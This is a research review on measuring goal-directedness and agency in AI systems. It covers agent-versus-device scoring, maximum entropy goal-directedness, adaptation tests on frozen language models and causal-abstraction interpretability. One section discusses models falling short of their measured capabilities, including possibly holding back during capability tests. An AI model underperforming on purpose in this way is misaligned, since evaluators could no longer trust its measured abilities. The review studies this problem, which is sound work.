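The roundabout route to a balloon still counts as agency because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there. The random walk shows a weakness in the method, which has no option for "neither". Pure guessing would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of either description. The method still assigns a probability of 92 per cent to "device", because that description fits the random moves slightly less badly.

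The result for switching goals depends on the table's model of an agent, which switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the agent has to keep a single goal throughout, its figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14 and the device description scores better. Whether the same trajectory is evidence for or against agency therefore depends on what the observer assumes about agents.

The list of goals matters too. Orseau and colleagues think it becomes less tempting to say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls once the rule "turn right at a wall" is available. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the experiment didn't compare that goal with the rule.

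### Why a reactive network can count as an agent

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contains a policy network that proposes a move for any board position. This network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues use it to show that an entirely reactive system can be simpler to describe in terms of goals. Describing the network directly would require listing a very large number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

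The network would therefore still be scored as an agent even if interpretability researchers found no search in it and no part that stores a goal. Conversely, a network with an elaborate planning circuit could operate only in a corridor where every plan has the same result, and a short input-output rule would then describe its behaviour as well as a description of it as an agent.

The prior determines how much a shorter description counts. One option is to give a device whose shortest description is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), regardless of its computing time. Any general programming language can express a planner, so an agent can always be rewritten as a device made up of a planner and a goal. The agent description's advantage is then at most the number of bits needed to write out the planner, however long the record of behaviour.

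The speed prior also penalises devices for the time they take to compute their outputs. This creates the opposite problem, because the model of an agent receives the best actions without any penalty for the planning needed to find them. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on goals, giving them a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). This would help, but they give no independent reason for a factor of two, and a different factor could change the classification in a close case.

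Very simple behaviour may not favour either description. Suppose a mouse has two moves, the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse goes right ten times in a row. A device with one context and an agent with the single goal of getting cheese both give this record a probability of 1/11, so the probability of agency stays at one half.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), drops the comparison with devices.

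To calculate it, they need a prediction of what a system with that goal would do at each level of competence. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. For a single choice of action d after observing s, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s)),

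where EU is expected utility and the sum runs over all available actions d′. When β is zero the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. A negative β favours the worst action. The score of a policy π with A possible actions is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/A)].

E_π is the average over what the system observes and does under its own policy. With several decisions, the terms add up.

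Take a mouse that sees whether the cheese is to its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility be 1 with the cheese and −1 without. The best-fitting prediction also gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

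The maximum for a choice between two actions is 1 bit. The score doesn't rise in proportion to success:

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

A mouse that always flees from cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is not accidental either, and they note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best β halves. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and actions, so raw scores from short and long tasks are not comparable.

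MEG has no device hypothesis, so the mouse on ice that always goes right scores the full 1 bit for cheese if going right happens to be the better choice, even if it does so from habit. It also scores 1 bit for the goal of landing on the right. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome, provided the observer considers every possible utility over each. MEG therefore cannot separate means from ends in such cases, which the test for terminal edges was designed to do.

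When the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of utilities. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff. They computed optimal policies for goal regions of different sizes. With a single goal square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for its true goal. With four goal squares, it scored only 18.9, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The best-fitting utility that their algorithm found for the four-square policy scored 35.4. That policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than its true goal did.

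The assumption about mistakes also has a large effect on the score. In a separate experiment, an otherwise optimal policy that made random moves at a rate of ε = 0.1 scored just 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility. This is probably because MEG is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while this policy was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume this policy's kind of error, so their method would probably rate it as more agent-like.

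Finally, an observer has to choose which outcomes the utility may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility always rewards doing exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes. They hope to apply MEG to interpretability by letting the utility depend on a network's internal activity instead.

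### Separating goals from ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want cheese very much and seldom find it. MEG would give it a low score, as would any measure that equates goal-directedness with success. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* contains the same warning: consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not a missing goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the capabilities it has. Their score is

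GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random),

where each term is an average return on the task. "Random" is the return from choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is the best return open to a system with the same relevant capabilities. For example, suppose a model has to build a tower from the two tallest of five blocks. A random pair is 15 cm high on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model with worse measuring skills could still score 1 by doing its best.

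The hard part is finding the achievable return. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues split a task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately. In the tower task, a model can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. The researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. Then they simulate the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is the return the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in the subtask.

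They gave eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four such tasks in March and April 2025. One task involved gathering information, one reasoning about which blocks to combine, one carrying out a plan despite disturbances, and one all three. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls too small to be certain about. Models typically failed by taking too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompting the models to try hard helped only somewhat. These models are well behind current ones, so the scores matter less now than the method.

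Everitt and colleagues interpret a shortfall as unwillingness to use a capability. They report that the shortfall is distinct from the decline in performance that comes with longer contexts. Combining skills may itself be a skill that tests of the separate parts would not measure, and this is harder to rule out. Conversely, if a model also holds back in the subtasks, the researchers will underestimate what it could achieve and score it too highly. The measure also takes the goal as given, so it can show that a model is not doing its best at a task, but not what the model is pursuing instead.

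### Cases where no choice makes a difference

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the maze without cheese that behavioural definitions, unless qualified, make every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This conclusion doesn't hold for MEG. If every action has the same expected utility, π_β is random for every β, so no mouse in the maze scores above zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero for a utility that the system's decisions cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in this maze, so all mice are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are right that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe MEG as a measure of evidence, since a system may have a goal without showing evidence of it.

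The agent-device comparison gives a similar result. When all A actions count as best, the goal of getting cheese gives a record of T steps the probability (1/A)^T / (T + 1). This is lower than the probability from random guessing by a factor of T + 1, so the cheese goal cannot make an aimless mouse score as an agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is trivially optimal. But because it has only one possible action, its maximum MEG is log 1 = 0, and they accept that the theorem may already deal with this case. Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone. Saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts the path more easily.

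Replacing the cheese with a black hole is meant to make the case harder. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so its choices lead through different states to the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the theorem may not apply if the causal model contains an arrow from the mouse's moves to its utility. But the score is zero even then, because under the definition it is zero whenever all policies have the same expected utility. The score changes only if the observer models the goal differently, for instance by valuing a late arrival over an early one. The mouse's choices then affect its utility, and a score above zero is reasonable.

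Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure from Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle the stone and the black hole, because it accounts for limited capabilities. But if no policy does better than random choice, the numerator and denominator of GD are both zero, so the score is undefined and a researcher has to choose a different task.

### Goals that differ only in detail

Fine-grained goals, such as getting this piece of cheese rather than any cheese, are a more serious problem. In general, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with those conditions plus another. If both goals would lead to the same action in every recorded situation, no behavioural score can separate them unless we prefer one in advance.

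Such a preference can mislead, as CliffWorld shows. The policy for four goal squares was optimal for the wide goal by construction, but MEG scored a narrow goal higher. An observer who took the best-fitting utility to be the system's goal would have been wrong about squares that the policy didn't need to visit. Blocking the nearest squares, or replacing the cheese, and observing the system's response settles particular comparisons, but finer distinctions always remain untested. Researchers therefore need to say which goals they are trying to tell apart.

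The last difficulty arises when there are other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which observes the other's decision while making its own. The causal graph then contains a loop, so the usual calculation of probabilities no longer works. If one mouse moves first, the loop disappears, but the later mouse still has to judge whether the earlier one is bluffing. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If a frozen network's opponents are also frozen, one can treat them as part of the environment and calculate a score as usual, but the difficulty returns when the opponents learn.

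### Whether goal-directedness is relative to an observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly from these problems that goal-directedness has no objective measure. On Dennett's view, several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside networks, and report an experiment in which classifiers could not tell a network's task from its weights. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with several agents. Still, they do not dismiss the measures as useless, and mainly want researchers to state their assumptions clearly.

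Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this. They call their definition relative in their paper's subtitle, and they describe its result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and knowledge.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) goes further than *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor also worked on. It studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without asking whether the system really is one. An observer may attribute to the system any combination of an environment and a success signal for which its policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The environment need not be the real one, since it represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings.

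Every system has at least one such interpretation, if only a trivial one in which nothing it does matters. A deterministic policy always has an interpretation under which it is the only optimal policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the full proof, which constructs a task where a system that has always followed the policy succeeds with probability 3/4 at each step, but can never succeed again after a single departure. Following the policy makes eventual success certain, while any other policy has some chance of departing from it before the first success. A randomised policy can never be uniquely optimal, since some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

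So the habitual mouse that always goes right is perfectly rational if it believes that going left would permanently ruin its prospects. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to identify agents by special features of their behaviour, and they cite the agent-device comparison as one such attempt.

Requiring that the beliefs change sensibly as the system learns may not exclude many interpretations, because McGregor and colleagues show that this requirement is easy to meet. If a policy is optimal for some environment, then after each step it is optimal for a version of that environment updated by Bayes' rule. The update has to assume that the system hasn't yet succeeded, even when it probably has. Suppose that only one success counts, and that a system succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, it enters a world where action A brings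 further success. If it fails, it enters a world where it needs action B. If it can't tell which world it is in, it should choose B, because it still needs a success only in the world where it failed.

Limits on a system can change which interpretations fit its behaviour. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver needs to take the second exit from a motorway but has no memory and cannot tell whether any exits have gone by. If the driver turns off with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. This random policy is the only optimal one without memory, and the beliefs one could attribute to the driver no longer update in the way described above. Knowledge of a network's internals, such as how much it can remember, could therefore affect which interpretations are available.

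The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than it may seem to, because it lets the observer invent both the goal and the environment with no penalty for complexity. Orseau and colleagues fix the environment and give each goal a prior weight. If they allowed the goal of doing exactly what the habitual mouse does, and gave it a prior weight that fell with its length, the agent description would gain nothing, because that goal would take about as long to write down as the mouse's input-output rule. The theorem shows that optimality alone cannot separate agents from devices, which is a good reason to state the extra assumptions. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on rationality may supply it.

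*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes a more realist view of goals. It proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals or only appears to have goals. These tests would measure something different from the scores above, since a reactive Go network might fail them and still be easiest to predict as a player who wants to win.

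Although the score is relative to an observer, anyone who fixes the same variables, candidate goals, prior and model of mistakes will get the same score for the same behaviour. But a mechanistic explanation can change the observer's prior. Suppose interpretability researchers reduced the weights of a Go network to a few short rules that predicted its moves equally well. For an observer who had known the network only as a list of weights, the device description would become much simpler, and the probability of agency would fall although no move had changed. A prior over all possible programs would have included the short rules even before anyone found them. Orseau and colleagues also allow priors that depend on the observer's background knowledge. Anyone who uses such a prior to check an explanation has to fix it before calculating either verdict, because otherwise the two verdicts may differ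 even when the explanation predicts every move correctly.

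## Choosing the system and the changes to test

A criterion of agency and a mechanistic explanation often apply to different systems. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, and most policies trained by reward (reinforcement learning) only together with their training. After training, the policy stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed world would have produced a different policy.

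Interpretability researchers usually study the frozen network. If the causal test classifies the network together with its training as an agent, even a perfect account of the network's circuits can't establish that result, because the circuits don't include the training process that would have made them different. A finding that the frozen network is not an agent also doesn't refute the claim that training shaped it to pursue a goal.

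Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, but their definition doesn't specify how much of that process to include. An image classifier would have turned out differently if its engineers had scored it on different labels, so together with its training it would also count as an agent. So would a spinal reflex together with evolution, since the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. As the system grows to include more of the process, the verdict depends less on the thing the process made. A workable rule is to look for the smallest system that still adapts to the change. For the thermostat, that system includes the designers. For a network, it depends on how information about the change reaches the network.

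### Three ways to present a changed world

For example, a network might steer a mouse through an icy maze towards cheese. At each junction, the network receives a picture of the maze and commands a step to the left or right. On an ordinary floor, the mouse goes the way the network commands with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. On a reversed floor, these probabilities swap, so a network that pursues the cheese should command the step away from it.

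The simplest way to present the change is to make it visible, for example by colouring reversed floors blue and ordinary floors white. A frozen network without memory can then adapt, provided its training included both colours. The explanation has to identify the circuit that detects the colour, the circuit that detects the direction of the cheese, and the point where the colour reverses the effect of the cheese.

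Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how the researcher defines the policy. A policy that maps whole pictures to commands is the same on both floors, but one that maps the cheese's position to commands, with the floor held constant over many episodes, differs between them. The network also responds to the floor's colour rather than to the ice itself, so it would steer the mouse away from the cheese on an ordinary floor painted blue. A visible cue therefore tests only changes that can appear in the input and that the network has learned to respond to in training.

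The experimenter can instead make all floors look alike and let the network keep a record of recent commands and landings. A recurrent network would keep this record in its internal activity, and a language model would have it in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues show how such a record leads to an arrow between mechanism variables. They use a bandit task, in which a system repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The mechanism behind the rewards affects the first reward, which affects the policy for the next choice. If the modeller leaves the first round out of the graph, a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy remains. A network's policy at any moment is what its weights do given the record so far, so the policy can change even when the weights are frozen.

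Here the explanation has to cover learning within the context, because an account of the circuit at a single moment explains only one of the policies. It has to show how the network stores each command with its result, revises its estimate of the floor, and reverses its commands based on the revised estimate.

The experimenter also has to decide how long to wait after changing the floor. Suppose the network starts by treating both kinds of floor as equally likely and weighs the evidence correctly, but assumes that the floor never changes. Each landing that matches the command multiplies the odds of an ordinary floor by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each mismatch divides them by 3. Twenty steps on an ordinary floor produce 15 matches and 5 mismatches on average, a lead of 10. If the floor then reverses, that lead shrinks by an average of 0.5 per step, so mismatches outnumber matches after about 11/0.5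 = 22 steps. An experimenter who stopped ten steps after the reversal would usually conclude that the network does not adapt.

If the network can neither see the change nor keep a record, only further training on reversed floors can change its policy. The explanation must then show why the learning rule, the reward and the new experience together produce a network that reverses its commands. Comparing the circuits before and after this training would show what changed in them, but would not be enough to predict it. The experimenter must also say whether training starts from the old weights or from scratch, since the old weights may preserve some earlier behavior.

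| How the change reaches the network | Smallest system that adapts | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the current input | Frozen weights | A circuit that combines the cue with the goal |
| Recorded in the history or prompt | Frozen weights and the record | Learning within the context |
| Through further training only | Weights and the training process | Training |

In their post about Mr Jones, MacDermott and colleagues take a similar distinction from Dennett, who separated agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They suggest making changes on different timescales and measuring how quickly a system adapts and how much performance it recovers. The same network can then pass the test on one timescale and fail it on another.

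### How far frozen language models adapt

Language models are the main exception to the rule that frozen policies don't adapt. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes networks that use rewards in the context to improve their policies while their weights stay fixed, even in bandit tasks where the best arms are the opposite of those in training. It argues that a single pass through such a network must carry out some reinforcement learning algorithm. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues instead that when prompts list earlier attempts with their rewards, the process is closer to imitating examples. Researchers would look for a circuit that uses rewards to revise the policy under the first account, and for one that copies earlier actions under the second.

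Reversal experiments with bandits are similar to the maze with unmarked floors. *S1CogBench* (2026) tests decision models with experiments from cognitive psychology, including one in which the better of two arms changes without notice. Three models adapted well. One of them, Jev, chose the new best arm in 36.7 per cent of the first five trials after a reversal and in 85.0 per cent of trials 15 to 19. Four others still chose it in only 42.7 to 55.0 per cent of the later trials, about as often as if they had guessed.

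Another model, Minitaur, chose the same arm on all 800 trials, although the probability it assigned to that arm ranged from 0.56 to 0.93. If the experimenters had drawn its actions at random from those probabilities, the chance of it choosing the other arm would have been as high as 44 per cent on some trials. So whether a network's behaviour changes can depend on the rule that turns its output into an action.

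*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model built to predict human choices, on a task where the rewards switched after 50 trials. Centaur's shift away from the old option was weak and varied greatly between runs, and some runs showed none. Another model in the study, which simply repeats choices, predicted recorded human choices reasonably well but mostly stuck to one option when it generated its own. A test of adaptation should therefore let a network act on the results of its own choices, because a record of someone else's choices may already contain the adaptation.

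*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a more demanding task. In each episode, a model chose between four actions in a series of cases, and a hidden rule determined which action was best. The model could test invented cases to learn the rule. Partway through, without notice, a new factor replaced one in the rule, and the effect of another reversed. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3 over the whole task, and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9.

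Six models had learned enough for the change to hurt their performance, and they lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch of cases afterwards. They recovered only partly, ending 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. When asked what had changed, models identified the replaced factor but missed the reversed one in 17.7 per cent of episodes, and identified the reversed factor but missed the replaced one in 4.1 per cent. This matters for tests that depend on a reversal, such as the reversed floor. However, both percentages come from the models' reports, and a model may adapt its actions without reporting the reason correctly, or report it correctly without adapting.

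By default, Wang and colleagues removed completed cases from the models' context. Keeping them in raised scores by 9.4 points on average, but forcing the models to try more cases did not help. The verdict on a frozen model can therefore depend on what the surrounding software keeps in the model's context.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared undisclosed changes with changes described in the prompt. They gave seven language models tasks to carry out by typing commands on a computer. From successful attempts, they worked out what each solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and then removed it. They kept a change only if it made the original solution fail but left the task solvable. In the largest of their three test sets, undisclosed changes reduced average success from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. Describing the change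 in the prompt, without saying how to deal with it, recovered 71.7 per cent of the loss on average.

Noticing a change often did not lead a model to revise its strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent, according to a language model that labelled each step. An explanation that covers only the circuit for detecting the change would miss this difference. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, proposes a way to locate such failures. If a system still predicts the old effects after seeing the new ones, it has failed to learn from its context. If it predicts the new effects correctly but acts badly, the fault may lie in its planning. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports the second kind of failure, in which language models kept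 an accurate map of how their tools behaved but did not use it when the tools changed.

Further training can change how well a frozen model adapts. Training on unchanged tasks raised the success of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on changed ones. When Singh and colleagues put changed tasks in half of the training set, the model solved 27.6 per cent of the changed tasks in the test and did about as well as before on the unchanged ones. Because the test used new tasks, this training improved the model's ability to adapt within the context, which is different from retraining a network for one new world. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a similar effect of training. After an error message showed that a tool now required a different setting, a model trained by reinforcement learning changed the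 setting, while one trained on examples ignored the message. But the message contained the answer, so this tests little more than whether a model reads its feedback.

The results show that some frozen language models adapt to new effects of their actions, but slowly, incompletely and less often when nobody tells them about the change. An all-or-nothing test could classify such a model as an agent based on any reliable change in its policy, even if the model falls far short of the best response that the theorem for the causal test assumes. The experiments also don't establish what the models value. Singh and colleagues kept only solvable tasks, so they never tested whether a model stops responding when its actions make no difference, a check that the test for terminal edges requires.

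### Which variables, and how much detail

Even for a fixed system, the labels that the causal test assigns depend on the variables in the model. Kenton and colleagues give a general rule: if a modeller leaves out a goal but includes its direct causes, the algorithms label those causes as goals, and if the modeller leaves out a decision, they label its direct effects as decisions. The mouse on ice shows how this happens:

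| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Choice, position | Choice | Position |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese |
| Choice only | None | None |

Suppose the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, but the model doesn't include the cheese. When the ice reverses the mouse's steps, the mouse switches from choosing right to choosing left, so it still lands mostly on the right. The algorithms therefore identify the right-hand square as the mouse's goal. This is correct within the model, but it leads to a wrong prediction once someone moves the cheese.

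Coarse values can hide adaptation altogether. If the experimenter records only whether the mouse moved, but not which way, its behaviour looks the same on every kind of ice. Finer variables can split one agent into several, as with the actor and the critic. A circuit-level explanation and a behavioural test of the whole network should therefore use variables that a researcher can translate into each other.

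According to Kenton and colleagues, a researcher must know how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanism variables. The possible values of a variable must cover all outcomes without overlapping, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another by definition. This last rule is easy to break with neural networks. Suppose a causal model has one variable for a network's whole policy and another for one of the circuits that compute it. An experimenter could then choose a policy that responds to the cheese and a circuit that makes such a policy impossible.

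Whether a system adapts can also depend on where its boundary is drawn. *RoboAda* (2026) adds a module to frozen robot policies, which succeed less often when the robot's physical properties change in ways they cannot observe. The module tracks how probable various explanations of the change are, and is meant to restore the success rate. If it works, the policy adapts only with the module, so an explanation of the policy network alone would leave out the part responsible for the adaptation.

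### Is agency always relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
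2. Nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries.
3. In some cases, one plausible choice of causal variables identifies an agent and another does not.
4. For nearly every system with inputs and outputs, whether it pursues a goal in a meaningful sense depends on an arbitrary standard.
5. Many systems are adaptive by one standard and not by another.
6. Therefore, any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame.

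The premise about boundaries is hard to dispute. One example from Abel and colleagues is a learning system built on a neural network, where the boundary could include every layer or only the last few. In the maze, drawing the boundary around the last few layers would make the signal for "blue floor" part of the environment. One could object that moving the boundary only changes which system we are asking about, just as a car and its engine have different weights but that doesn't make weight relative. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument also rests on the other three properties.

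For the premise about causal variables, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose worked example gives it less support than one might expect. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or not. Kenton and colleagues model this with three different sets of variables. Which variables are labelled as decisions and goals changes between the models, but every model contains both, so the example doesn't show that an agent can disappear when the variables change. The premise is still true, and MacDermott and colleagues have a better example. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only his sprinkler and his grass, but he would in a model that also included his walks around the garden.

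The premise about goals starts from the problem that any behaviour fits some goal, if only a trivial one. An observer therefore needs a standard for which goals are meaningful, as with the behavioural scores, but that standard need not be arbitrary. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible basis for choosing one, although they have not worked out such a principle.

The premise about adaptation fits the network with coloured floors well. Someone who counts any change in output as adaptation will call the network adaptive, while someone who sees one fixed rule that turns pictures into commands will not.

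If the conclusion means that the verdict on every system varies between frames, the premises don't fully support it. Two of them are only about some or many systems. Even if each property depends on the frame, whether a system has all of them may not. A system could be the source of its actions but not adaptive in one frame, and adaptive but not the source of its actions in another, so that it is not an agent in either. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and still needs a formal proof. It does follow that nobody can reach a verdict without first settling these questions, explicitly or by default.

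This weaker conclusion is enough for comparing a verdict with a mechanistic explanation, and the comparison narrows the choice of frame. An explanation already applies to a particular network with particular inputs and outputs, so a researcher who wants to check it should apply the criterion of agency to the same network, or extend the explanation to cover whatever else the criterion includes.

### What to fix in writing before testing

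- **The system:** the weights, plus any memory, tools, added modules or training that belong to it, and the rule that turns its output into actions.
- **The variables:** their possible values, how to measure and set each one, and which of them are mechanism variables.
- **The goals and changes:** the candidate goals, changes that would distinguish them, and at least one condition in which the system's actions make no difference.
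- **The route:** whether each change is visible, recorded in the history or followed by retraining, and how long the system has to respond.
- **The standard for adaptation:** how large and how reliable a change in the policy must be to count.
- **The scope of the explanation:** which circuits, learning within the context or training it covers, and which of the planned changes it can therefore make predictions about.

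## Showing that a circuit does what the explanation says

After choosing the system and the changes to test, researchers need an explanation that is well supported and precise enough to yield predictions. Suppose they claim that, in the network that steers a mouse over ice, one part estimates how commands affect where the mouse lands, another estimates which side is better for getting cheese, and later parts combine the two estimates. They must show that each part carries the information they attribute to it, that the network uses this information, and that it combines the estimates as they describe.

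### What a probe leaves open

Researchers often start by training a probe, which in the maze might tell blue floors from white ones by the activity of a few neurons, the network's individual units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that a probe of unlimited power measures only how much information about a concept the activity contains, while a deliberately simple probe measures how easy that information is to extract. Neither measurement shows that the information affects what the network does.

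The maze network receives a picture that includes the floor, so its early layers will almost certainly encode the floor's colour, whether or not later layers use it. A probe could detect the colour even in a network that always outputs a step to the right.

Ablation, which means disabling some neurons and observing the result, comes closer. If the mouse then loses its way on blue floors, the network probably needs those neurons. Geiger and colleagues note that ablation tests whether a network uses a concept without showing how. Disabling neurons that estimate the effect of commands could have this effect, but so could disabling neurons that only help to process blue pictures. To test the claimed role, researchers have to set the neurons to a specific different value and check that the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

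### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make this test exact by treating both the network and the explanation as causal models without chance. The network is the low-level model L, whose variables are the activities of its neurons. The explanation is a high-level model H with far fewer variables. An alignment connects them:

- For each variable X in H, it picks out a set of neurons that stands for X. These sets do not overlap, and the alignment ignores any neurons left over.
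- For each X, it supplies a function that translates the activity of those neurons into a value of X. The function must be able to yield every value of X, but it can be undefined for activity that never occurs.

Together, these functions give a map τ from states of the network to states of H, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on H. H is a constructive abstraction of L if

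τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. L_i is the network with intervention i in force, and Solve gives the values that all the variables then take. Intervening on the network and translating the result must therefore give the same answer as translating the intervention and running H.

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, records the activity of the neurons that stand for X, and copies it into a run on a base input. The experimenter then makes the same swap in H. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and H give the same output. This measure is less demanding than the full definition, which compares all the variables. If the source and the base are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the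 score is ordinary accuracy.

A single neuron often helps represent several concepts. For example, one neuron might hold f + k and another f − k, where f is the floor and k is the position of the cheese. Copying either neuron would change both f and k. Researchers can first convert the activity into new coordinates, here half the sum and half the difference of the two neurons, which equal f and k. They then make the swap and convert back. In distributed alignment search, they train a rotation of the activity so that swaps in the new coordinates match H as closely as possible.

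### An example with four pictures

Suppose the maze network sees one of four pictures, with a white (ordinary) or blue (reversed) floor and the cheese on the left or the right. The researchers' high-level model has four steps:

- Estimate the effect of a command: E = +1 on a white floor and −1 on a blue one.
- Estimate the value of the outcomes: V = +1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left.
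- Combine them: C = E × V.
- Act: command "right" if C = +1 and "left" if C = −1.

For example, the base could be a picture of a white floor with the cheese on the right, and the source a picture of a blue floor with the cheese on the left. The network commands "right" for both pictures. If the experimenter copies the activations of the neurons for E from the source into the base, H has E = −1 and V = +1, so it predicts "left". This is a strong test because the network doesn't command "left" for either picture on its own.

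The four pictures make 16 pairs of base and source. The table gives the results for three things the supposed E neurons might really hold, assuming the rest of the network works as H describes. Random guessing would give a probe an accuracy of 50%.

| What the neurons hold | Probe for floor colour | Accuracy over all 16 pairs | Accuracy over the 8 pairs with the cheese on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
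| The effect of a command, which later parts use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A copy of that signal which nothing uses | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The finished decision C | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The unused copy gets a perfect probe score. It also gets half the swaps right, because H predicts no change whenever the two floors have the same colour, but it gets none of the eight swaps that should change the command. The last row shows how a poor choice of pairs can mislead. If the experimenter changes only the floor between source and base, copying the finished decision has the same result as copying E. The results differ only when the position of the cheese differs as well.

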